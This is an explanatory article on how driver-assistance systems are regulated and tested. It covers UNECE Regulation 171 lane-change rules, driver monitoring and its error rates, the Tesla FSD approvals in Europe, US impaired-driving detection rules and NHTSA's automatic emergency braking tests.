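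The best-known case occurred in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. A Tesla Model X using Autopilot steered into the paved triangle between a motorway lane and an exit. The triangle had lines on both sides, as a lane does. The car hit the barrier at the end of the triangle, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that limitations in the car's vision software had caused the steering error, that the system gave no alert, and that the driver had not responded, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone.

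Researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab showed in 2019 that three small stickers on the road surface could create a false line and cause a Tesla on Autopilot to steer towards the oncoming lane. They chose the stickers' positions deliberately, so their test does not measure how often a tar seam has the same effect.

UNECE deals with such errors mainly through documentation. The manufacturer must list any system boundary that the system cannot detect, and must explain to the authority why this does not make the system unsafe. For highway merges, the regulation uses the weaker wording "shall aim to", so one missed merge does not prove that the car breaches it.

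### How much room a lane change needs

A driver may request a lane change or confirm one that the system proposes. Some newer systems can also start one on their own after notifying the driver. In each case, the system has to determine whether the gap behind the car in the new lane is large enough.

UNECE's limits on lane changes depend on how hard the driver approaching in the other lane would have to brake. That driver must not need to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting either 0.4 or 1.4 seconds after the lane change begins. The distance between the vehicles must never fall below what the car changing lanes covers in one second. UNECE defines the lane change as beginning when a front tyre crosses the marking, and the car must normally have indicated for at least 3 seconds by then.

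The shorter delay applies if the system detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least one second while its own car was moving towards the line. Presumably the approaching driver could also see this movement and has already used part of the reaction time. Otherwise, the system has to allow 1.4 seconds.

The minimum gap is the sum of three distances:

closing speed × delay + closing speed²/(2 × 3 m/s²) + own speed × 1 second

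Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and another is approaching at 130 km/h. The closing speed is 8.3 m/s. With a delay of 1.4 seconds, the other car gains 11.7 m before it brakes and 11.6 m while braking. The one-second gap adds 27.8 m, which makes about 51 m in total. The distance rises steeply if the other car is faster:

| Speed of approaching car | Gap with 0.4 s delay | Gap with 1.4 s delay |
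|---|---|---|
| 110 km/h | 30 m | 33 m |
| 130 km/h | 43 m | 51 m |
| 150 km/h | 65 m | 79 m |
| 180 km/h | 119 m | 141 m |

If the system detects no vehicle, it must assume there is one at the edge of its actual rear sensing range. The assumed vehicle travels at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. For a lane change that the system proposes and the driver confirms, the assumed speed is the limit plus 10 per cent, also capped at 130 km/h. UNECE also requires the system to calculate as if it had already detected the assumed vehicle's full width for a second, so the shorter delay applies. In the example, the rear sensors therefore have to reach only 43 m. At 60 km/h on the same road, they would have to reach 87 m because the closing speed is higher, so a system with a short rear range may be unable to pull out from behind a slow truck.

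The assumed speed can be far too low. On stretches of German motorway without a speed limit, a car may legally approach at 180 km/h. Suppose the rear sensors reach 80 m and such a car is just beyond that distance when the lane change begins. The system assumes 130 km/h, calculates that 80 m is more than enough and changes lane. To preserve the one-second gap, the other driver has to brake at 5.7 m/s² after 0.4 seconds, almost twice the braking the rule is meant to require. If the driver takes 1.4 seconds to react, preserving the gap would require 11.7 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. Even after that delay, braking at about 5 m/s² would prevent a collision.

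To spot the difference, the driver changing lanes would have to know that the sensors reach 80 m and that the system has assumed a car approaching at 130 km/h. UNECE requires the manufacturer to describe the detection capabilities to the authority, but its list of what the car must show the driver includes neither the range nor the assumed speed. The driver would also have to judge the real car's speed in the mirror, which takes more than a glance. From a car travelling at 100 km/h, a car 119 m behind looks more than a fifth larger after one second if it is travelling at 180 km/h, but only 7 or 8 per cent larger if it is travelling at 130 km/h.

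During a lane change, the system may add up to 1.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration to that caused by the bend, as long as the total does not exceed 3.5 m/s². At 1.5 m/s², moving over by one 3.5 m lane takes at least 3 seconds. If the system will brake during the change, it must account for this when it calculates the gap, and it may not normally brake harder than 2 m/s².

### When a trained network plans the path

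Because the gap calculation uses a formula, anyone who knows the speeds and the sensing range can check whether the car should change lanes. Checking is much harder when a single neural network turns camera images directly into a planned path, because the network may not produce separate estimates of the lane or the approaching car's speed that a tester could compare with the road.

Tesla took this approach with version 12 of Full Self-Driving. According to its release notes, a network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of written code for city driving. Paul reports in *Tesla’s FSD Push In Europe Hits Another Snag* that version 15 has a display called Reality View, which shows the driver what the car detects and how it plans to proceed. Such a display can reveal that the car is about to take the wrong lane, but it does not give the driver a rule for predicting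 what the car will do in the next merge.

A car may also respond differently to the same scene. A trained network normally gives the same result for identical input, but two runs on a test track never produce identical images, because the light changes slightly, for example, or the car arrives a few centimetres further to the left. Some planners also choose at random among several suitable paths. A few successful runs therefore prove little, because a car that mishandles a scene once in ten runs still has a 73 per cent chance of passing three in a row.

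The lane-change rule also applies to these systems, because UNECE limits how the car may affect other traffic, whatever software it uses. The manufacturer must show the authority how the system's design implements the rule. One way is to add a conventional check that rejects any lane change the network proposes if the gap is too small. The authority can read this check, but it still cannot determine why the network proposed the path. If the check uses the same assumption about undetected traffic, it also has the same problem with the car at 180 km/h.

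An update that retrains a network to handle merges better can unintentionally change its behaviour at roadworks. A manufacturer must notify the approval authority when it modifies the approved type, and the authority decides whether to require further tests.

### The 2026 amendments to the UN rules

The original version of Regulation No 171 left the requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank, and countries then added them in stages. The first series of amendments took effect on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). As Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) explains in *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について（UN-R171 関係）* (2025), these amendments introduced requirements for hands-off lane keeping and lane changes on motorways, and they also cover lane changes that the system starts while the driver's hands are on the wheel. A second series followed in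 June 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records.

Two further proposals from 2026 address algorithms that are not rule-based. One would amend the original regulation and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, add a paragraph on "non-repeatable outcomes" to the annex on physical tests. The other would amend the first series and, according to the same source, clarify the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms. The drafters appear to treat variable results as a problem for test procedures. Neither summary mentions a ban on trained planners or a duty to explain individual decisions. A new introductory paragraph would state that the regulation reflects current technology and that its authors will keep reviewing it on the basis of data.

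Both proposals would also loosen the lane-change rule at low speed. Up to 60 km/h, a system could depart from the gap assessment if the manufacturer explains its approach to the approval authority, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes for the first series. A practical reason is that drivers in dense city traffic often accept gaps that the formula would reject. But a tester could then no longer calculate the minimum gap from the regulation alone. Another addition would require the manufacturer to describe what the system does if it detects that the driver has stopped paying attention during a manoeuvre.

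UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted both proposals in May 2026 and put them forward for a vote in November, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). At the working party's January session, China's representative had asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before adopting more amendments, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each stage added new uses and did not correct safety defects. This answer explains the repeated amendments but does not provide the evidence the two countries had asked for. Norway also warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

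### Approval in Europe and the United States

Tesla's system reached European roads through an exemption. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026 under Article 39 of the EU type-approval regulation. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) describes Article 39 as a mechanism for new technologies that do not comply with existing rules. After testing the system for 18 months, RDW concluded that proper use "makes a positive contribution to road safety", according to CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*.

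The evidence behind that conclusion is disputed. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that independent researchers called safety statistics that Tesla had given RDW misleading marketing. RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). In June the Dutch authorities reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. That is an average of only about 600 km per car, and the result depends on which incidents counted as relevant.

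By early December 2026, twelve EU countries had allowed the system, which Tesla now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The twelve account for 28.6 per cent, according to Tesla Mag's *Avec possibilité de vote* (2026). Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4 per cent, still short of both thresholds. Germany supports EU-wide approval. TechCentral.ie reports that France will not authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag found no public French position.

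The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) notes that the responsible committee may vote on 15 December. If the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it will also end, according to the Danish road authority, cited by TechCentral.ie.

In the United States, Tesla needs no such approval. CNA reports that drivers there can already subscribe to the software, although it is the subject of consumer lawsuits and federal investigations after crashes and reports of traffic violations. In Europe, an authority tests each update before release and can refuse it. RDW says in Blik op Nieuws' *RDW staat 'zelfrijdende' Tesla toe op Nederlandse wegen* that the American and European versions differ in software and functions and are not comparable. Crash rates from American roads therefore can't establish how safe the European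 version is, nor is the Dutch approval evidence that the American version is safe.

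## How the system judges whether the driver is paying attention

Combined assistance depends on the driver noticing its mistakes. In the earlier example of a car steering out of its lane, an attentive driver had only 0.3 seconds left to correct the steering, and a driver reading a text message would have had no time. Cars with combined assistance therefore monitor the driver as well as the road.

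No sensor measures attention directly, so the software infers it from signs such as hands on the wheel. UNECE defines driver disengagement as "the system's determination" that the driver cannot currently perceive, plan, decide and intervene safely. By this definition, a driver who is watching the road counts as disengaged if the camera misreads their eyes, and someone who is daydreaming while facing forward doesn't count as disengaged.

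### From hands and eyes to a judgement

The simplest method uses a sensor in the steering column to measure torque, the turning force the driver applies to the wheel. If the torque stays below a threshold for a set time, the software registers that the driver has let go. A hand resting lightly on the wheel may not reach the threshold, and a weight hung on the rim can exceed it. Some cars instead have a touch sensor in the rim, which detects even a light grip. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

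To tell where the driver is looking, the car needs a camera facing them, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software locates the eyes, nose and mouth, calculates which way the head is facing and estimates the direction of gaze from the pupils. It then works out which part of the cabin or road the driver is looking at, and starts a timer if that part has nothing to do with driving. If the dashboard is 75 cm from the driver's eyes, an error of 3 degrees moves the estimated point by about 4 cm. This hardly matters when the driver is looking at a phone in their lap, but it can matter when they are looking just above the dashboard.

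Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2025) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns first and the eyes follow, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move and the face stays forward. A system that measures only head posture will miss most lizard movements. UNECE therefore requires combined assistance to track gaze, and allows head posture as a substitute when the system cannot determine gaze or when head posture shows distraction sooner. The manufacturer specifies which areas are relevant to driving, but cannot include the dashboard, so the system treats a long look at the speedometer as inattention.

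To detect drowsiness, the software can measure how much of the time the driver's eyelids cover most of the pupil. It can also check the driving for signs such as drifting within the lane or sudden steering corrections. Euro NCAP calls this second method indirect monitoring because no sensor observes the driver.

Indirect monitoring works less well when the car does the steering, because the path then reflects the system's control more than the driver's. Assistance with speed alone can also affect the path. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) reports that, among 29 people in a driving simulator, using cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead improved lateral control. A steadier path is therefore weak evidence that the driver has become more alert.

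### What none of these signals measures

A driver can hold the wheel and look at the road while thinking about something else. The European Commission lists cognitive distraction alongside visual, auditory and manual distraction, and UNECE concedes that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

The way a driver uses the assistance may not reveal their mental load. Halin and colleagues had each participant drive the same route six times, for about eight minutes each. On three of the drives, a voice asked them to add pairs of two-digit numbers. The arithmetic did not significantly affect how much they used cruise control, but they used it less in complex traffic. With only 29 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it does not support treating cruise-control use as a sign of mental load.

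### From the first warning to an automatic stop

For a driver who looks away and does not look back, the original version of UNECE's regulation sets these outer limits at speeds above 10 km/h:

| Latest time after looking away | What the system must do | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Request eyes on the road | 180 m |
| 8 s | Intensify the request, with sound or vibration | 290 m |
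| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control | 470 m |
| 18 s | Start an automatic stop | 650 m |

A manufacturer may warn earlier or skip stages. But if the system warns as late as the rules allow, a driver who looks away 180 m before a stationary queue reaches it just as the first request appears. Until then, only the car's own braking can prevent the crash. UNECE requires every vehicle with combined assistance to have emergency braking too, but the UN limits on impact speed for cars only cover tests at up to 60 km/h.

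The automatic stop adds about another 330 m if the car slows from 130 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s², which brings the total to nearly a kilometre. A car that can make lane changes proposed or started by the system must also be able to move to a slower lane or the emergency lane on a motorway when this is possible and safe. After more than one automatic stop, the driver must not be able to reactivate the assistance until the car is next started.

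The European Transport Safety Council's *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* criticises the first limit, arguing that five seconds is 2.5 times what is considered safe. That implies a limit of two seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 72 m. A shorter limit would produce more unnecessary warnings, for example when a driver at a junction takes a long look outside the areas the manufacturer has listed.

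Repeated short glances are harder to regulate. A driver counts as attentive again after looking at a relevant area for long enough, with a minimum of 0.2 seconds. If 0.2 seconds always sufficed, someone could look at a phone for 4.8 seconds out of every five without triggering a request. UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy against this but lets them decide the details. Euro NCAP treats such glances as a separate type of distraction because their effects on the driver's awareness add up.

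The system follows a separate, slower sequence when the driver's hands are off the wheel. It must ask for hands on the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is not looking away. It must intensify the request within another ten seconds and start the automatic stop within ten more. A driver who watches the road but never touches the wheel can therefore continue for up to 30 seconds before the stop begins.

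Drivers who respond still need time to deal with the traffic. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 real takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance ended.

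The study did not test monitoring, and many of its drivers had started braking or steering before the assistance switched off, so they had probably noticed the problem themselves. A driver who was looking at a phone until an alert came would start with less information. Wang and Zhou also cite Eriksson and Stanton, who found that people took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when the situation was not urgent. The UN sequence allows as little as five seconds between the demand to take control and the automatic stop.

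### What changes when hands-on requests disappear

These times come from the original version of the regulation. The first series of amendments is now in force and, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, allows systems to skip requests to hold the wheel. For hands-off driving, this removes the sequence that can last 30 seconds and makes gaze the main check. MLIT planned to apply the amended rules in Japan to new models from September 2029 and to models already in production from September 2031. A buyer can tell which version a car meets from the first two digits of its approval number: 00 means the original version and 01 the first series.

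The second series goes further by permitting manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not on other roads.

The proposal to amend the first series, due for a vote in November 2026, would also extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs describes these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions and no level crossings or junctions. At the working party's May session, Norway asked what safety benefit the extension would bring, and China objected that the "highway-like" category did not fit its road classification.

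A fair test of a hands-off system that monitors gaze would compare it with a system that monitors both gaze and hands, which the original version of UN Regulation No. 171 already required. Supporters instead compare it with an older hands-on system and argue that it is no less safe. In a letter about EU exemptions, ETSC replied that the older rules, UN Regulation No. 79, are the wrong benchmark. This objection is good because ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* describes the monitoring rules in Regulation No. 171 as a significant improvement on the older ones.

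### How often the judgement is wrong

Manufacturers rarely publish error rates for driver monitoring, and even more rarely break them down by eyewear, eye shape or skin tone. The best count of unnecessary alerts is for monitoring based on steering torque. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, gave 14 people a Tesla Model 3 for a month each. They received 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles of driving with Autopilot. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not applying enough force for the sensor to detect.

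AAA, the US motorists' association, compared four cars in 2022. The two with driver-facing cameras warned inattentive drivers much sooner than the two that relied on steering-wheel sensors. Four cars are too few to represent the market, but the result fits how the sensors work.

The camera's infrared light passes through many sunglasses, but some lenses block it. The software can then rely only on head posture, which UNECE permits, so it may miss a driver who looks down without moving their head. If the system detects that it has temporarily lost visual monitoring altogether, it must not steer the car out of its lane.

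Eyelid measurements can fail for drivers with narrow eyes unless the software adjusts to each person's normal eye opening. In 2022 the Chinese motoring blogger Chang Yan complained that his Xpeng car had mistaken his eyes for a sleeping driver's. His complaint shows how a fixed threshold for eye opening can affect some groups much more than others, although one case does not give an error rate.

The evidence on how skin tone affects driver monitoring is mostly indirect. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify gender from photographs, using 1,270 faces. The highest error rate was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. These figures cannot be applied to cars, because driver monitoring is a different task and skin tones differ less in infrared than in visible light. But they are a reason to ask a manufacturer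 for results by group instead of one average.

### Drivers learn what satisfies the sensor

Drivers in the IIHS study also adapted to the warnings. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated because the driver did not respond quickly fell by 64 per cent. But the drivers also became more likely to look away, do other things and take both hands off the wheel around the time of an alert. They had learned how to answer the warnings, but not necessarily to pay more attention. The study covered only fourteen drivers in one car model, so it cannot show how common this is.

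Drivers did other things at the wheel before combined assistance was widespread. The European Commission cites 2010 research by Klauer and colleagues in which drivers spent about 23.5 per cent of their driving time on secondary tasks. To show that assistance makes distraction worse, a study has to compare distraction among drivers using it with that kind of baseline. UNECE nevertheless expects the problem to grow as systems improve, because drivers supervise a system less when they trust it more.

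US crash investigators have found the same weakness in torque-based monitoring. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing the road, and the driver died. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. In the Mountain View crash two years later, the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that steering torque is a poor substitute for measuring a driver's engagement, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

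NHTSA later reviewed 956 Tesla crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. After further crashes, NHTSA began examining in April 2024 whether the recall had been enough. These cases show that monitoring can fail for long periods, but they can't show how often it fails, because the investigators selected cases in which a crash had occurred.

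Crashes can still happen when a camera monitors the driver. In 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-off system that uses camera monitoring, after two fatal night-time crashes into stationary vehicles.

### What drivers may know and switch off

Under UNECE's rules, combined assistance may start only if it can monitor the driver, so a driver who objects to the camera has to do without the assistance. The manufacturer must explain free of charge how the system detects disengagement and how it handles privacy, but the rules do not require the manufacturer to publish error rates.

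The EU also requires warnings that work without combined assistance. It defines a drowsiness and attention warning as one that assesses alertness "through vehicle systems analysis", so it needs no camera. A separate distraction warning, which alerts drivers who stop paying attention to the traffic, has been compulsory in all newly registered cars and vans since 7 July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU imposes sweeping car safety upgrades, eyes zero road deaths by 2050* (2026).

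Above 50 km/h, the distraction warning must come after at most 3.5 seconds of looking away, which is stricter than the five seconds for combined assistance. Drivers can switch off both warnings, but they come back on the next time the car starts. A driver can therefore stop false alarms for one journey, but one whose eyes the camera always misreads has to switch the warnings off on every journey.

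EU law also requires both warning systems to process data in a closed loop, delete it immediately afterwards and give no third party access. This protects drivers from surveillance, but leaves a driver who disputes a warning with no image to check it against. In the United States, no federal safety standard sets such limits for driver cameras. According to Tesla's owner's manuals, cabin images stay in the car unless the owner enables data sharing, so protection there depends on the company's policy and the owner's settings.

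Other countries may adopt similar warnings. In 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved Regulations No. 182 on drowsiness and No. 183 on distraction, both based on the EU rules. All 35 parties present voted for each, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* and *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*.

### Impaired drivers and the "kill switch" dispute

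In 2021 the US Congress ordered NHTSA to require new passenger vehicles to have technology that prevents or limits driving when it detects impairment. According to Mondaq's *The Government Mandated “Kill Switch” Coming To A Vehicle Near You* (2026), manufacturers could monitor the driver's performance, measure whether blood alcohol has reached 0.08 per cent, or combine the two. Performance monitoring could use eye movements, steering and braking, much like the systems described above. But a false detection could prevent or limit driving, which is more serious than an unwanted chime.

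The law does not provide for government control of cars. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, claimed that it would give the government such control, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. Mondaq explains that software in the vehicle would make the decision and that no agency could log in and disable a car. Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) opposes the requirement but accepts that it creates no remote control for the police or government. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* also reject the rumour that such switches will arrive in 2027.

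The objection about errors is much stronger. Representative Thomas Massie gives the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, after which her car classifies her as impaired and deactivates itself. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that even one false positive in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober drivers every day.

NHTSA's figures suggest that the carmakers were being cautious. Blaze Media reports that the agency estimates Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. One false positive in 10,000 trips would then affect about 62,000 trips a day. NHTSA told Congress in February 2026 that even 99.9 per cent accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed. An error on one trip in 1,000 would mean 227 million errors a year, so the agency's estimate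 must rest on further assumptions.

False alarms are a bigger problem because drunk driving is rare. If one trip in 1,000 has an impaired driver and the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time for both sober and impaired drivers, it would stop about as many sober drivers as impaired ones. Current technology does not reach that accuracy near the legal limit, where NHTSA called the error rate "unacceptably high".

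Supporters argue against further delay. Drunk driving kills more than 10,000 people a year in the United States. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost five relatives to a driver with almost four times the legal blood-alcohol level, told the Associated Press that every request for more time means more deaths. Her case also suggests a compromise that the error figures don't rule out. A system that acted only when a driver was well above the limit could avoid many borderline mistakes and still stop some of the most dangerous drivers, though it would miss others.

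Chris Swonger of the Distilled Spirits Council, a drinks-industry association that supports the law, says no data would be shared. The law does not guarantee this, and Mondaq notes that it does not specify who receives the data, how long they may keep it or how they must secure it.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing the funding, and a repeal bill was still waiting for a committee vote in February. NHTSA had not proposed a rule by 24 October 2026, according to Blaze Media, so no car has to contain the technology yet. The agency also has to decide what a car should do if it detects impairment while moving, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash. Blaze Media's *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming* says the law requires no appeal, human review or time limit for unlocking a car. Unless Congress changes the law, a sober driver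 will have those protections only if NHTSA writes them into the rule or the manufacturer offers them.

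## How to measure whether the system's decisions are right

Emergency braking, like impairment detection, is hard to measure because the events that matter are rare. Many drivers go for years without a real emergency, and a false activation can be almost as rare. Track tests and crash statistics mainly show whether the system brakes when it should, while false-activation tests and complaints concern braking without cause. Logs from cars in use can cover both, but only if someone works out which activations were justified.

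### Track tests

On a test track, engineers drive the car towards a soft dummy of a pedestrian or another car and record whether it stops in time. They control the speed, the light and the road surface, so they can compare cars directly.

NHTSA's track tests for FMVSS 127 cover only part of the required speed ranges, which extend to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The test car approaches a stationary, slower or braking vehicle at up to 100 km/h. In one test that carmakers find especially difficult, both vehicles are travelling at 80 km/h, between 12 and 40 m apart, when the one in front brakes. The pedestrian tests use lower speeds and take place in the dark as well as in daylight, because 77 per cent of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to NHTSA. In every test, the car must not touch the target.

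Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to give each car several attempts, for example by requiring five successes in seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests. It may repeat a test, and the car has to pass every time. A car with a one-in-five chance of hitting the target on each run would pass the five-in-seven rule 85 per cent of the time, but would have only a 21 per cent chance of completing seven runs without contact.

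Good systems can also fail the strict rule. A car that fails an average of one run in 100 has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 runs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed to NHTSA's own research on three cars at 16 to 40 km/h, in which the time to collision at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h on a dry road, a car that would have stopped just short of the target hits it at about 20 km/h if it brakes 0.15 seconds late. A manufacturer that wants its cars to pass every time therefore has to make them brake earlier than an average run requires, which can cause more false activations on the road.

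NHTSA replied that its tests take place in ideal conditions, where a mature system should succeed every time. Its evidence that carmakers could achieve this was mixed. Among the 2023 models it tested, only one avoided contact at every speed in every scenario with a vehicle ahead, and even that car failed some runs of the hardest test. Because the car cost less than the market average, NHTSA argued that compliance would not require expensive new technology.

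NHTSA also cited tests by IIHS, the insurers' research institute, in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided a collision in every run rose from 10 per cent for model year 2023 to 56 per cent for model year 2024, although some of the increase may reflect which models IIHS chose. The tests also covered only one scenario, at a speed well below the standard's top test speed, and a car needs about twice the distance to stop from 100 km/h as from 70 km/h.

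Whether a car has emergency braking at all is a much weaker measure. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles in the United States. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualifies if it slows the car by at least 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, which start at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h), or by 5 mph (8 km/h) in both. A car that hits the target at 15 mph (24 km/h) in the faster test can therefore qualify. Many current systems do much better, and since 2024 IIHS has used a harder test whose targets include a motorcycle and a semitrailer. Those results are more useful for comparing two cars than the equipment list, which shows only whether each car has emergency braking.

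### The proposed delay to 2031

In November 2024 NHTSA presented the IIHS results as evidence that carmakers could comply by September 2029. Two years later it proposed moving the deadline to 2031, citing poor results at high speed and in low light. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The poor results came from preliminary tests of model-year 2025 cars. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the tests were part of the New Car Assessment Program, the government's safety ratings for buyers.

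The announcement gives no pass rates, so it does not show how far these cars fell short. It does not necessarily contradict the IIHS results, because a system can stop reliably from 70 km/h in good light and still fail at 100 km/h or in the dark. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

The extension to 2031 is still only a proposal, although Land Line reports that major carmakers "now have until" then. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts a final rule. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The plan predates November. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the Department of Transportation said in March 2026 that it was preparing a two-year extension, in a statement to the court hearing the carmakers'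 challenge.

NHTSA says it is worried that manufacturers might be unable to certify some models by 2029 and would then have to stop selling them. Critics consider this implausible. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, calls the delay unnecessary, noting that the original timetable gave the industry more than five years and that 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of emergency braking.

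The 90 per cent figure does not support Chase's case much, because the voluntary commitment sets such a low standard. Her argument about time is stronger, since almost three years remained when NHTSA proposed the extension. She also finds it inconsistent that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless vehicles, which rely on automatic braking too. But those vehicles usually carry more sensors than an ordinary car, so their performance is poor evidence of what carmakers can achieve across all their models.

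Delaying the standard could lead to many avoidable deaths and injuries. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 non-fatal injuries a year. A two-year delay would not lose all of that benefit, because NHTSA expected many models to comply early as manufacturers redesigned them. NHTSA also assumed in its estimate that false activations would not become more common. That assumption is now open to question, because in 2026 NHTSA asked the public for data on false activations and the danger of unexpected braking.

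### Tests for false activations

FMVSS 127 also includes two tests in which the car should not brake. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick, like those that cover trenches at roadworks. Metal reflects radar strongly, and a radar that measures height poorly may not distinguish a flat plate from an obstacle. In the other, the car drives between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 m apart in the neighbouring lanes. Testers run both tests with and without the driver braking.

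A car passes NHTSA's false-activation test if the system adds no more than 0.25 g of deceleration to the driver's own braking, which is enough to slow the car by about 9 km/h every second. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, wanted the test to allow no automatic braking, arguing that passengers would notice 0.25 g and that it could confuse the driver. NHTSA kept the limit because gentle automatic braking is hard to distinguish from the effects of wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and because it thought such braking was unlikely to cause a crash. The limit applies to peak deceleration, so a short, hard false activation would fail even though a long, gentle one could pass.

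Suppliers and carmakers opposed both tests. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' association, argued that an engineer could program a car to pass any specific false-activation test, and that current sensors were no longer prone to the errors these tests were designed to detect. Volkswagen and Hyundai doubted that the scenarios resembled real driving. NHTSA agreed that the tests "establish only a baseline", but replied that being unable to test every situation was no reason to drop them. It wanted to prevent known faults from returning with new technology.

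The steel-plate test can reveal a known weakness, and a car that fails it clearly has a problem. But a car could pass it repeatedly and still brake for the shadow of a bridge. Porsche suggested using the false-activation tests in UN Regulation No. 152, which include a curved road and a turning scenario. NHTSA considered these relevant but kept its own two tests. None of these tests measures how often a car brakes without cause on ordinary roads.

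NHTSA also asked whether, instead of tests, manufacturers should keep documents showing how they designed their systems to avoid false activations. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported this, since engineers can deal with many more situations during development than a regulator can stage on a track. Consumer Reports and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted documents only in addition to tests. NHTSA chose the tests, but it can still demand such documents in a defect investigation. It warned that it may treat excessive false activations as a safety defect even in a car that has passed the tests.

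### How far a car has to drive

The dispute over FMVSS 127 produced no measured rate of false activations per kilometre, so the next two calculations use rates invented for illustration.

Suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 500,000 km and brakes without cause once in 50,000 km. Even if it brakes for every emergency, ten of its eleven interventions over 500,000 km are false. Yet almost all its decisions are right. At an average of 50 km/h, the car covers 50,000 km in 1,000 hours. Software that checks the road ten times a second makes 36 million decisions in that time, and only one of them makes the car brake without cause.

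A driver of such a car will probably conclude, correctly, that the system is usually wrong when it brakes. But if each justified intervention prevents a crash, the system still prevents more crashes than it causes as long as fewer than one in ten false activations leads to a crash. Severity also matters, since a light bump from behind does much less harm than a collision that kills a pedestrian.

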